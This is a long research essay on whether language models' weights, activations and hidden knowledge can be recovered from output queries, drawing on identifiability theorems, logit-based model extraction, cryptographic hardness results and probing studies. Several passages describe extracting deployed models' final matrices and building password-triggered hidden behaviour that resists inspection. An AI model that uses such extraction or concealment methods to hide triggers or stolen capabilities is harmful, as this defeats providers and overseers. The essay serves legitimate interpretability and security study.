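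C is A with the signs of both units reversed. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing a unit's sign changes the output by a linear term. In A the two linear terms are s and −(s − 1), which add to the constant 1. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) describes this symmetry and finds it in many common activation functions, including GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

The example does not contradict Rolnick and Körding, because the linear terms cancel only by coincidence. If A's first outgoing weight were 1.01 instead of 1, the reversal would leave a slope of 0.01 that two hidden units could not cancel. Someone who knew that the network had two hidden units and could measure its outputs exactly could then identify the AND unit. So whether a fact in the activations is recoverable can depend on whether the weights are generic.

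### From all inputs to a finite number

The early theorems require the output at every input, but more recent methods use a limited number of queries. Fiedler and colleagues estimated second derivatives of smooth networks from nearby queries. For a network with D input coordinates and m units, they proved that a number of outputs proportional to D²m is enough to recover "entangled weights", which mix the weights of successive layers. They then used heuristics that worked in their experiments to assign these to layers and find the remaining parameters.

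Martinelli and colleagues recover a network's weights by training several "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of an unknown "teacher". Students the same size as the teacher tend to get stuck during training, so the researchers use students up to four times as wide. A student that reproduces the teacher perfectly must contain at least one copy of every teacher unit, along with surplus units that cancel out or contribute nothing of their own. The surplus units vary between students, so the units that recur in all of them are probably the teacher's. This method recovers each unit's incoming weights up to sign or scale, and the recovered layers are less than 10% larger than the teacher's.

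The choice of queries can determine whether a student network trained to imitate a teacher's outputs also recovers its weights. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a teacher with one hidden layer of 512 units and about 407,000 parameters, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Students that closely matched the teacher's outputs on those images had very different weights. The average cosine distance between corresponding weight vectors was 0.72, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. Beiser and colleagues then added copies of the images with random noise that made every pixel brighter or every pixel darker. With 180,000 queries in total, the distance fell to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

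Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, recovered a larger network, with 1.6 million parameters, from 5.5 million queries. No parameter was off by more than 0.0001. They also recovered a network with seven layers. They chose inputs on which a group of candidate copies disagreed most. They assumed that they knew the architecture and that the network had been trained by gradient descent from standard random weights. Even so, the method sometimes failed on networks whose layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly. The smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, is nearly 80 times as large as the largest network they recovered.

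### Attention

Language models also contain attention blocks, and these turn out to be surprisingly easy to recover in isolation. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a single attention head that takes vectors x₁, …, x_N and returns one number:

f = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ·v), where α = softmax(x₁ᵀWx_N, …, x_NᵀWx_N)

The inquirer wants v and the d-by-d matrix W. If the input is a single vector x, its attention weight is 1, so the output is x·v, and d such queries give v. With two vectors, u + eⱼ and eⱼ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the weight on the first is σ(uᵀWeⱼ). The inquirer can invert the sigmoid function σ, so each query gives one linear equation for column j of W, and d such equations determine the column. In total this takes d² + d queries, or 590,592 for vectors of GPT-2's length.

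With several heads, the outputs no longer determine all the weights. If two heads have the same W, they always attend to the same vectors, and the output depends only on the sum of their vectors v₁ + v₂. If v₂ = −v₁, the heads cancel in every output, although someone with activation access could still read what each one computes. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proves that heads sharing the same W are the only obstacle. After merging such heads and dropping those that cancel, 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries recover the H heads that remain. That is about 28 million queries for one attention block with GPT-2's 12 heads.

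Recovery is much more fragile when attention layers are stacked. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved that the outputs of a stack of single-head attention layers generically determine each layer's attention scores. But each layer averages its input vectors, which makes them more alike and leaves less variation for later layers to act on. If a layer makes all the vectors identical, the later attention scores can take any values without changing the outputs, so no number of queries or extra digits of precision will reveal them.

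Even when the outputs determine the scores, the scores in later layers may barely affect the outputs. When Konda scaled the weights that set the scores by a small factor t, the outputs' sensitivity to those weights shrank as t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³ for layers one to four. In a two-layer example with one unknown number, output noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ was enough to make the typical error in estimating that number larger than the number itself. Konda's stacks lack the step in real language models that adds each layer's update to the old vector. That step can counteract the averaging, and Konda has not measured how often trained networks have this weakness.

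### When hidden layers are visible

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) compares the output-only methods above with querying a network while also seeing every hidden layer. For smooth networks with q parameters, it proves that the outputs at almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function, so two networks of the same design that agree on those inputs agree on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The theorem does not determine the weights or give a fast way to find them.

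Visible hidden layers make the problem much easier for fully connected networks. If layer i computes xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) with an invertible activation function σ, then

σ⁻¹(xᵢ) = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

Both xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁ are known, so the equations relating them are linear in the weights. For almost all networks, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough to solve for the weights. For 12 layers of 768 units, 769 inputs are enough, compared with about 14 million if only the outputs are visible.

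| Network | Outputs alone | Hidden layers also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, fully connected | 2q + 1 inputs fix the function | one more input than the widest layer's width fixes the weights |
| ReLU, fully connected, L layers | no finite number fixes the function; about Lq ln q inputs approximate it | about q ln q inputs approximate it |
| Attention layers only, h heads | 2q + 1 inputs fix the function | d(2h + 1) + 1 specially chosen inputs fix every layer's function |

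No finite set of inputs is enough to determine the function a ReLU network computes. Three hidden units can together add a narrow spike to the output and contribute zero everywhere else, so a spike could lie between the inputs tested.

With enough outputs, an observer can determine the function a smooth network computes and closely approximate the function a ReLU network computes. An observer who also sees the hidden layers needs fewer runs. However, knowing the function is not always enough to determine the activations, as networks A and C show.

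### Do language models meet the conditions?

Knowing the architecture is probably the least serious condition. Developers of open-weight models publish it, and some of the theorems show that it can be recovered along with the weights. Generic weights are also a reasonable assumption for a network that starts from random values, for the same reason that its activations almost surely differ between prompts. But if the weights are close to a non-generic case, the inquirer needs extremely precise outputs.

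The condition that every unit affects the output is harder to check using queries alone. Even units connected to the output can fail it, because queries cannot detect attention heads that cancel each other out.

Commercial language models return text or, at best, rounded log probabilities, rather than exact outputs. Kim and Kim proved that small errors in the outputs cause proportionally small errors in the recovered weights, but the constant of proportionality depends on the model and can be arbitrarily large. Estimating a probability near one half from sampled text to within 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the noise level at which recovery failed in Konda's example, would take about 10¹³ samples.

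The most basic mismatch is in the inputs. Rolnick and Körding find a bend by querying ever closer points, but no prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attention methods use arbitrary vectors as input, whereas a user can choose only from the vectors the model assigns to its tokens. The theorem of Sarangi and colleagues covers almost every choice of real-valued inputs, but the token vectors are one particular choice and may be an exception. The two-bit networks are proof that a restricted set of inputs can leave a network undetermined.

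This does not prove that prompts leave a language model undetermined. GPT-2 accepts vastly more prompts than twice its number of parameters, and it would be surprising if their exact logits left much room for a different network of the same design. But none of these theorems proves that the logits leave so little room.

### Logits and the last activation

For one layer, the argument for querying holds under conditions that a language model can meet. As before, the logits are z = U h_L, with h_L now standing for the last activation after rescaling. Suppose that U has full column rank, meaning that no two different activations give the same logits. Then the matrix UᵀU is invertible, and

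h_L = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz

Substituting this into a linear probe's weighted sum, w·h_L, gives

w·h_L = v·z, where v = U(UᵀU)⁻¹w

For every linear probe on the last activation, h_L, there is a linear probe on the logits with exactly the same output. An observer limited to linear probes therefore gets as much usable information from the full logits as from h_L. The inquirer can find the matching probe without knowing U, by training a probe on the logits of labelled examples. In GPT-2, 768 suitably chosen logits contain all the information in h_L.

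Log probabilities work almost as well. They differ from the logits by an amount that is the same for every token, so they lose information only if some change in h_L would raise all the logits by the same amount. The inquirer can also get the logits for the activation at an earlier position by cutting the prompt short there and querying again.

The earlier example of the toxic compound fails the condition on U because its unit had zero weight in the output, which means a column of U was all zeros. The derivation also does not cover earlier layers, and the rescaling removes the activation's original length. Where the derivation applies, a probe on the last activation may beat a model's written answers and still add nothing to what the full logits provide, so a fair test should include a probe on the logits.

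Carlini and colleagues used this link in 2024 to extract the final matrix of deployed models. The logit vectors for different prompts all lie in the space that the columns of U span, so the dimension of that space gives the length of h_L. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the Claude and GPT-5 families returned no log probabilities, and many other services returned only a few. Full logits are now available mostly for open-weight models, whose users can read the activations anyway.

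A few log probabilities still give some access to h_L. If uₜ and uₛ are the rows of U for two tokens, Chlenski and colleagues note that the constant cancels in the difference:

log p(t) − log p(s) = h_L·(uₜ − uₛ)

The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", called the log-odds, is a linear probe on the last activation. But the model's weights fix the probe's direction, so someone querying the model cannot retrain the probe to detect a different fact.

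### Approximate copies

Someone who cannot recover the exact weights might study a similar model instead. Chlenski and colleagues tested this idea with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They gave each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of its answer. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, to see how much the answer depended on that sentence.

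Models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt led to it. For the median pair of models, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variation in the other's. The same measure was 45% for the effects of deleting a sentence and 17% for the effects of deleting a single word. Repeated runs of the same model agreed at 91% or more, so random variation accounts for little of the gap.

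Much of the gap for sentences arises because the models can distinguish questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. The two figures were 50% and 43% among questions whose correct answer is yes, and 41% and 43% among those whose correct answer is no. When both models were right, they agreed more about the effects of sentences than about their exact confidence. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations transfer imperfectly between models than that they transfer worse than answers.

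It is also a study of outputs. The effect of deleting a sentence is the difference between the model's outputs on two prompts, so a perfect copy of the input-output function would reproduce it exactly. The disagreements show that models can match fairly well on ordinary prompts and still differ on altered ones. Similarly, the student models of Beiser and colleagues matched the teacher on images of digits but differed widely from it on pictures of clothing, and their weights were wrong.

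The same distinction explains why the two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues could have such different activations. The networks' images look identical, but they match only closely, and on a finite grid of pixels. Identifiability theorems require exact agreement, usually at every real-valued input, including the points between pixels.

A copy can also miss the knowledge that made the original worth studying. In *Faithful to What?*, surrogate models closely matched the predictions of regression networks but failed to reproduce the networks' advantage over simpler models. Suppose a network predicts toxicity better than older methods but differs from them on only 3% of compounds. A copy that agrees with the network on the other 97% may have learned nothing toxicologists did not already know.

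## How many queries recovery would take

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Each extra token multiplies the time by 50,000.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, so an inquirer might skip those. Suppose about 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a text. There are then about 10¹³ sensible prompts of ten tokens, which would take less than three hours to run at the same speed. But even a fairly short question can be 40 tokens long, and there are about 10⁵² sensible prompts of that length. An inquirer who skips the gibberish also never finds out how the model responds to it.

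Nobody will ever fill in the table by querying every entry, but someone may be able to work out most of it from a small part.

### Why the size of the table proves little

Suppose a function takes 1,000 bits and returns w·x + b. A table of its outputs has about 10³⁰¹ entries, but someone who knows the function has this form can recover it with 1,001 queries. The all-zeros input gives b, and each input with a single 1 gives one weight once b is subtracted.

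The number of queries needed depends on how many functions are still possible and how quickly the answers rule them out. If every answer eliminates half the candidates, 20 queries reduce a million candidates to one. The same counting gives a minimum for GPT-2, whose 124 million parameters take up about 2 billion bits when stored at 16 bits each. An output token carries at most 15.6 bits, so determining arbitrary values for all the parameters would take at least 127 million output tokens. A laboratory could collect that many, but there may be no queries whose answers are that informative.

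Two families of functions show how much this matters. Each has one function for every n-bit string a, so both have 2ⁿ candidates, with tables of the same size. With bit strings read as whole numbers, a threshold function returns 1 if the input x is at least a, and 0 otherwise. A password function returns 1 only if x equals a.

To find the threshold a, the inquirer queries the middle of the range, learns which half contains a, and repeats. With n = 100, this takes 100 queries. The method is fast because each query depends on the previous answer. Finding a password of the same length takes about 6 × 10²⁹ queries on average.

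### One secret input

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, use a slightly more general password function as their basic example of a function that queries cannot efficiently reveal:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

Here α is a secret string of n bits, and β is a message that the function returns only on α.

We can work out the expected number of queries exactly. Let N = 2ⁿ, and let α be equally likely to be any of the N inputs. Every query that misses α returns 0. Until the first hit, then, the inquirer has seen nothing but zeros, whatever α is. The inquirer is free to choose each query in light of the earlier answers, but those answers are always the same. Any strategy therefore amounts to a list of inputs that the inquirer could have written down in advance. If the list has no repeats, α is equally likely to be at each position,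 so the average number of queries needed to reach it is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2

Choosing queries at random doesn't help either, because it amounts to picking one of these lists at random, and no list has a better average. After q different queries, the chance of having found α is q/N. With n = 100, a billion queries find α with probability about 10⁻²¹, and the average search takes 2 × 10¹³ years at a billion queries a second.

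A copy that always returns 0 agrees with C on every input but one. Its average accuracy is almost perfect, but it lacks the important information about C, which is the input where C doesn't return 0.

### Functions that look random

C is perfectly predictable except at one input, but cryptographers have designed functions, called pseudorandom functions, that an outsider cannot predict anywhere. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish its answers from a table of coin flips, even when the outsider chooses the inputs. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

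So no efficient learner can predict such a function. Suppose a learner queried the function for a while and then predicted its answers to new inputs correctly 60% of the time. No learner can do better than 50% on a table of real coin flips, so a 60% score would distinguish the function from coin flips, which is supposed to be impossible. This argument goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. Some candidate pseudorandom functions need only a few layers of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A few ReLU units can reproduce a threshold gate, so a shallow ReLU network can compute the same function on bits.

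Queries with real-valued inputs might still give the key away, just as bends in the output gave Rolnick and Körding the weights of their networks. Chen and colleagues blocked this route with a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi. If f is the pseudorandom function on bits and z is the real-valued input, the network's output is

ReLU(f(sign(z)) − penalty(z))

where sign(z) turns each positive coordinate into 1 and every other coordinate into 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump, and the approximation fails near zero. The penalty is large wherever it fails, which forces the output to 0 there. Since the penalty does not depend on the key, anyone who can query f on bits can work out the network's answer at any z. Queries between the bits therefore provide no information that queries on bits do not.

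The theorem assumes that small networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every small network with L + 2 hidden layers to a mean squared error of 1/16 on normally distributed inputs, even if it can query any point. Six layers are enough for this result if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard basis for cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient query algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, and Chen and colleagues leave the depths in between as an open question.

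The identifiability theorems are consistent with this result because they establish only that the outputs determine the weights, not that anyone can compute the weights in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If each one-bit answer rules out half of the remaining keys, slightly more than 128 answers leave only the correct one. The inquirer then has enough information to identify the function but no feasible way to find the key. With C, by contrast, the difficulty is the number of queries needed, so a faster computer would not help.

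A real language model is much more likely to have a secret input than to contain a pseudorandom function. Training on examples is a form of learning, so by Valiant's argument no efficient training run could have learned a pseudorandom function from examples of its answers, although a developer who had the key could build the function into the weights. But a few training examples that contain both α and β may be enough to teach a model to respond to α, whether someone put them there on purpose or the model memorised an obscure document.

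### A secret that every program gives away

The hardness of learning does not by itself prove that looking inside a network would help. A result that Barak and colleagues first presented in 2001 bears on this directly. It concerns obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its code. Ideally, anything one could efficiently compute from the rewritten code, one could also efficiently compute by running the program on chosen inputs. Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for all programs. For a neural network, having the code corresponds to weight access, and running the program corresponds to output queries.

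Two programs illustrate the idea. The first, C, returns β on input α and 0 on every other input. The second, D, takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone with the code for both C and D can feed C's code to D, which returns 1. If C is replaced with Z, a program that always returns 0, D returns 0 instead. So anyone with the code can tell whether they have C or Z without learning α or β. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because D only runs the program it is given.

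Someone limited to an efficient number of queries can do hardly better than guess whether the program is C or Z. Both return 0 on every query other than α. The inquirer may also send programs to D, but has only a list of C's answers so far, not a program for C. A made-up program passes D's test only if it returns β on α, and the chance of that is one in 2ⁿ when α and β are random strings of n bits.

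Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, with an added input bit that selects which one to run. Circuits and networks have fixed-length inputs, so the code for the joint program may be too long to fit into D. To get around this, D provides the bits of α in encrypted form and carries out logical operations on encrypted bits. Someone with C's code can then work through it gate by gate on the encrypted α, without knowing what α is. When the result decrypts to β, D outputs α. Someone without the code can request the same operations but does not know which ones to request. This version assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

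In the strongest form of the theorem, anyone with any program for the function can reconstruct the entire original program in time roughly proportional to the square of the running time. With queries alone, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing one particular bit of the original from a coin flip.

Every program for the function reveals the same secret, so the secret is a property of the function. The complete table of outputs is itself an extremely long program for the function, so someone with unlimited queries would also find the secret. By contrast, even the complete table does not reveal the AND unit in network A. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that recovery can require too many queries to be practical, but not that it can be impossible in principle.

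Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and training is unlikely to produce it. But if factoring large numbers is hard, some functions of this kind can be computed with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, so a shallow ReLU network could compute them.

The theorem also holds when the available program has a tiny chance of being wrong on each input. Barak and colleagues left open whether something similar holds for programs that are right on most inputs but always wrong on a few. Copies learned from queries are likely to be like this. For instance, Z copies C with an error on only one input, and running D on Z reveals nothing about C.

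If queries are enough to learn a function exactly, the learned copy is also a program for that function, so reading the original's code adds nothing to what we know about the function. Whether a language model's activations carry knowledge that queries cannot recover therefore depends largely on whether language models are closer to these cryptographic examples or to functions that queries can learn.

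### Language models of low logit rank

The best reason to think that language models are learnable comes from two papers by Golowich and colleagues, both about the table of logits with a row for every prompt. Each column of the table stands for a continuation f followed by a possible next token z. In the row for prompt h, the entry is

L(h; f, z) = log p(z | h, f) − the average of log p(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

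This is the logit of z after the prompt and the continuation, shifted so that the logits for all the tokens average zero. A model has logit rank d if d rows are enough to build every other row as a weighted sum. Equivalently, every entry is a product of two lists of d numbers, one for the prompt and one for the column:

L(h; f, z) = φ(h)·ψ(f, z)

The d numbers in φ(h) then contain everything about the prompt that affects what the model will write next.

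The readout guarantees a low rank only for the token right after the prompt, whose logits are U h_L. For later tokens, h_L depends on both the prompt and the continuation through many nonlinear layers, so the architecture does not force the rank to be small. If the rank is small anyway, the model behaves like a much simpler one. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model of exact logit rank d is equivalent to one that stores d numbers, multiplies them by one matrix to get the next token's logits, and updates them by multiplying them by another matrix, chosen according to the token drawn.

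In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues published an algorithm that learns such models from logit queries. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw texts from the model. For each length, choose a set of basic prompts from the beginnings of these texts, so that their rows can approximate the others on a short list of test continuations.
2. Draw new texts, and use the basic rows to predict the model's logits at every point in them.
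3. If a prediction is wrong, add the continuation that exposed the error to the test list and start again.
4. When every prediction is accurate enough, stop and keep the basic rows as the copy.

The procedure ends because every error reveals a direction in the d-dimensional space that was missing from the test list. This can happen only about d times for each position in the text.

The theorem covers texts of k tokens from a vocabulary of m tokens. If the model is close enough to logit rank d, the algorithm very probably produces a copy that assigns every set of texts a probability within ε of the model's. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of logit queries in the proof is

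k¹³ d⁴ m / ε⁴

For ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 5 × 10²⁹ queries. That is far fewer than the 10⁴⁷ possible prompts, but it would still take 16 trillion years at a billion queries a second. The advantage over querying every prompt grows with prompt length. At 100 tokens, the formula gives 5 × 10⁴² queries, while the number of possible prompts is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

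The formula gives an upper limit, so the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With d = 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences, although one, in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper", didn't make sense.

### Do real models have low logit rank?

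Golowich and colleagues measured parts of the table for a range of open models and calculated each part's singular values, which show how much each independent direction contributes. For the language model OLMo-7b, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). The exponents for most other models were also slightly above ½ in absolute value.

The error left after keeping r directions depends on the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. If the singular values decay with an exponent above ½, this sum converges, so a fixed number of directions is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table grows. Below ½, the number of directions has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the low-rank structure seems to come from training.

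However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the same pattern continued indefinitely, it would take about 4 × 10¹³ directions to account for 90% of the sum of the table's squared entries. The errors in the predicted probabilities could be smaller than that suggests, but a rank can still be far too large to use even if it doesn't grow with the table.

The theorem requires an average error per entry below about d^(−9.5), but in OLMo2-1b the error fell only as d^(−0.1). Ignoring constants, these are 10⁻¹⁹ and 0.63 at d = 100. At the observed rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many basic rows. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not know whether a better algorithm could close it.

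Golowich and colleagues got more encouraging results when they generated text. They took 50 passages from Wikipedia and expressed each passage's row as a weighted sum of the rows for nonsense prompts, which they made by shuffling tokens among other passages. To continue a passage, they queried OLMo-1b on the nonsense prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the logits using the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the resulting predictions were closer to OLMo-1b's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint were.

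Finding the weights required querying the passage itself, followed by shuffled continuations, but weights fitted on these nonsense continuations also worked on sensible ones. A learner that sees only a small part of the table relies on this kind of regularity.

The evidence suggests that language models are unlikely to look like pseudorandom functions on ordinary text, but it does not yet prove that anyone could learn a commercial model accurately at a reasonable cost. The algorithm also needs logits, which many services no longer provide. Sampled text can replace them, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits. Users can avoid this problem if the service lets them raise the temperature, because a high enough temperature makes all tokens similarly likely.

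### What the learned copy leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the copy is accurate on typical text, since it weights every text by how likely the model is to write it. Each of the algorithm's queries consists of the beginning of one sampled text, one arbitrary token, and a stretch of another sampled text. If the model reveals a fact only after a 20-token password that it would almost never write itself, the algorithm will almost certainly never try that password.

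The function C shows that low logit rank does not prevent this. A language model based on C would write n random bits and then one final bit, which is also random unless the first n bits are exactly α. At each prompt length, only the prompt that matches the beginning of α has a row with nonzero entries, so the logit rank is 1, the lowest possible for a table that isn't all zeros. For large n, a copy that ignores α easily satisfies the theorem's guarantee, so the algorithm can meet that guarantee without recovering α.

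The copy also has nothing that corresponds to the model's intermediate layers, so it can't be used to train a probe on the original's layer 6, for example. For each new token, it solves linear constraints to find how to combine the basic rows.

### Activations also depend on the input

Someone with activation access still has to choose which inputs to run, and may never choose one that triggers a rare behaviour. *Endogenous Interpretation* (Nappa, 2026) describes the same problem for analysts of deliberately scrambled programs. An analyst who sees a program's full internal state at every step can always tell apart two states the program has passed through, but learns nothing about states it did not reach in any of the recorded runs.

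A network with one hidden unit can compute C, and it shows what each level of access offers. Give the unit a weight of 1 for every bit that is 1 in α, a weight of −1 for every bit that is 0 in α, and a constant equal to 1 minus the number of 1s in α. The unit's weighted sum is then

s = 1 − (the number of bits in which x differs from α)

ReLU(s) is 1 when x = α and 0 for every other input. Multiplying it by β gives C.

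If the inquirer can read only ReLU(s), which is 0 on every input except α, the search takes as long as it would with outputs alone. If the inquirer can read s before the ReLU, every run reveals how many bits are wrong. The inquirer can then flip one bit at a time to learn whether each was right, and find the whole password in at most n + 1 runs. With n = 100, that is at most 101 runs, compared with an average of 6 × 10²⁹ output queries.

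Activations on ordinary inputs can reveal a rare trigger only if something in the network responds to inputs that nearly match it. A trained network may well do this, since nothing in gradient descent particularly favors a unit that stays at exactly 0 until every bit is right. But it may not, and someone who built the trigger deliberately could try to prevent it. Finding nothing with a probe on a million ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence about what the network would do on a prompt unlike any of them.

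Weight access is different because the weights determine what the network does on every input, including inputs nobody has run. In this network, the signs of the unit's weights encode α, so the inquirer can read the password from them without running the network.

But having the weights does not guarantee success either. A designer could have the network apply a one-way function to the input and compare the result with a stored value, much as websites check passwords without storing them. The designer could also encrypt β with α as the key. Someone who studied the weights might then discover that the network was checking for a password, but would still have to guess α to read β.

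## Answers a model computes but does not give

Language models that were not designed to hide anything sometimes answer a question wrongly while a probe on their activations gets it right. These results bear on the weakest of the three claims, that today's questioning methods miss some knowledge. How strongly they support it depends on where the answer is lost between the activations and the text, because that determines whether a different query would have found it.

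### Four ways to lose an answer

A model's output may omit a result it has computed because the answer format cannot express it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images whether photographs contained some object, such as a bicycle. When the question was not about people, a linear probe on the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still detected with 94% accuracy whether a person was in the picture. A probe on the logits for "yes" and "no" scored 50%, no better than chance.

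Using several hundred of the largest logits brought the accuracy back up to 92%, which fits the earlier result that full logits can determine the last activation. With only the top 20 logits per query, as some commercial services allow, the accuracy was 58%. But it is much simpler to ask the model whether there is a person in the picture.

A result can also affect the logits without changing the answer. Suppose a model always scores YES above NO, but by a wider margin when YES is correct. Its most likely answer is always YES, but anyone who can see the two logits can recover the result by comparing margins across questions. Someone who sees only text can sample many answers to each question and count the rare NOs, or try a prompt that makes the model less likely to say YES.

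A model can also use intermediate steps that it does not state. Asked for the capital of the country that contains Timbuktu, a model may first compute "Mali" and then print only "Bamako". The inquirer can ask for the country, or ask the model to write out its reasoning, but this requires some idea of what the step might be. A step that affects the answer also affects the outputs for other prompts, but as with the AND unit, those effects don't always identify the step.

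Finally, a model may almost never produce an answer that it would accept as correct if someone else proposed it. Drawing more samples is a poor way to recover such an answer. Asking "Is it X?" works better, but only if the person asking already has X in mind. Otherwise, they need a prompt that changes how the model reaches its answer, such as an instruction to reason first.

### Knowledge as ranking

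Gekhman and colleagues defined hidden knowledge precisely enough to measure it. Take a question q, a set of right answers (one name in several wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones. Let Ω be the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a wrong answer ã, and let S be any method that uses the model to give an answer a score. Then

K(q; S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

The sum runs over the pairs in Ω, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so K is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question.

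A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score T, computed from its activations, satisfies

average K(T) > max over S in E of average K(S) + Δ

Here E contains every score that uses only the model's output probabilities, and Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

One of the study's questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them ordered three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true ordered five pairs correctly, and a probe on its activations ordered all eight correctly.

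The three models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues added the model's top answer to the 1,000 samples for each question, along with the true answer if it was missing. Another language model then marked every candidate right or wrong.

The activation score came from a linear probe, which Gekhman and colleagues trained on 2,000 other questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They compared it with three output scores:

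- the probability that the model would produce the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct

The probe beat all three output scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because the score from asking Llama whether an answer was true worked much better than the other two.

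The main objection is that the definition compares the probe with every possible output score, but the study tried only three. A single better score would shrink or close the gap. To find one, an inquirer could try rewording the question, putting worked examples in the prompt, letting the model reason before judging an answer, or training a classifier on the full logits. The probe also had an advantage in training, since it learned from 4,000 labelled answers while the output scores used no labels.

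Gekhman and colleagues tried only one kind of probe, so a better one might widen the gap. But no experiment can test every output score, so the study is good evidence that these three ways of questioning the model miss something the activations contain, and much weaker evidence that all ways of questioning do.

### Recognising an answer and finding it

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. An answer missing from that many samples very probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one of them. The 9% falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model gave the right answer in different words.

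In these cases, the researchers supplied the answer. The probe picked it out of a list, but someone who doesn't know whom a person married would need a list that includes the spouse. Gekhman and colleagues note that such a question has about 8.2 billion plausible answers. The models' top answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the list raised it to 32.0%. Most of the improvement was therefore available only to someone who already had the answer.

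Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found something similar using outputs alone. They started a model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token.

Some of that help comes from the information in the first token. Someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. As a control, Sok and colleagues also tried the first token of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "L" for London, choosing pairs to which the model gave about equal probability. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models could therefore distinguish some right answers from wrong ones even when they would not have started the right answer themselves.

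Finding the right start without the answer key was much harder. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1 8B and kept the continuation the model scored highest. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but the model usually scored its own wrong answer higher, so the search helped no more than a standard decoding method.

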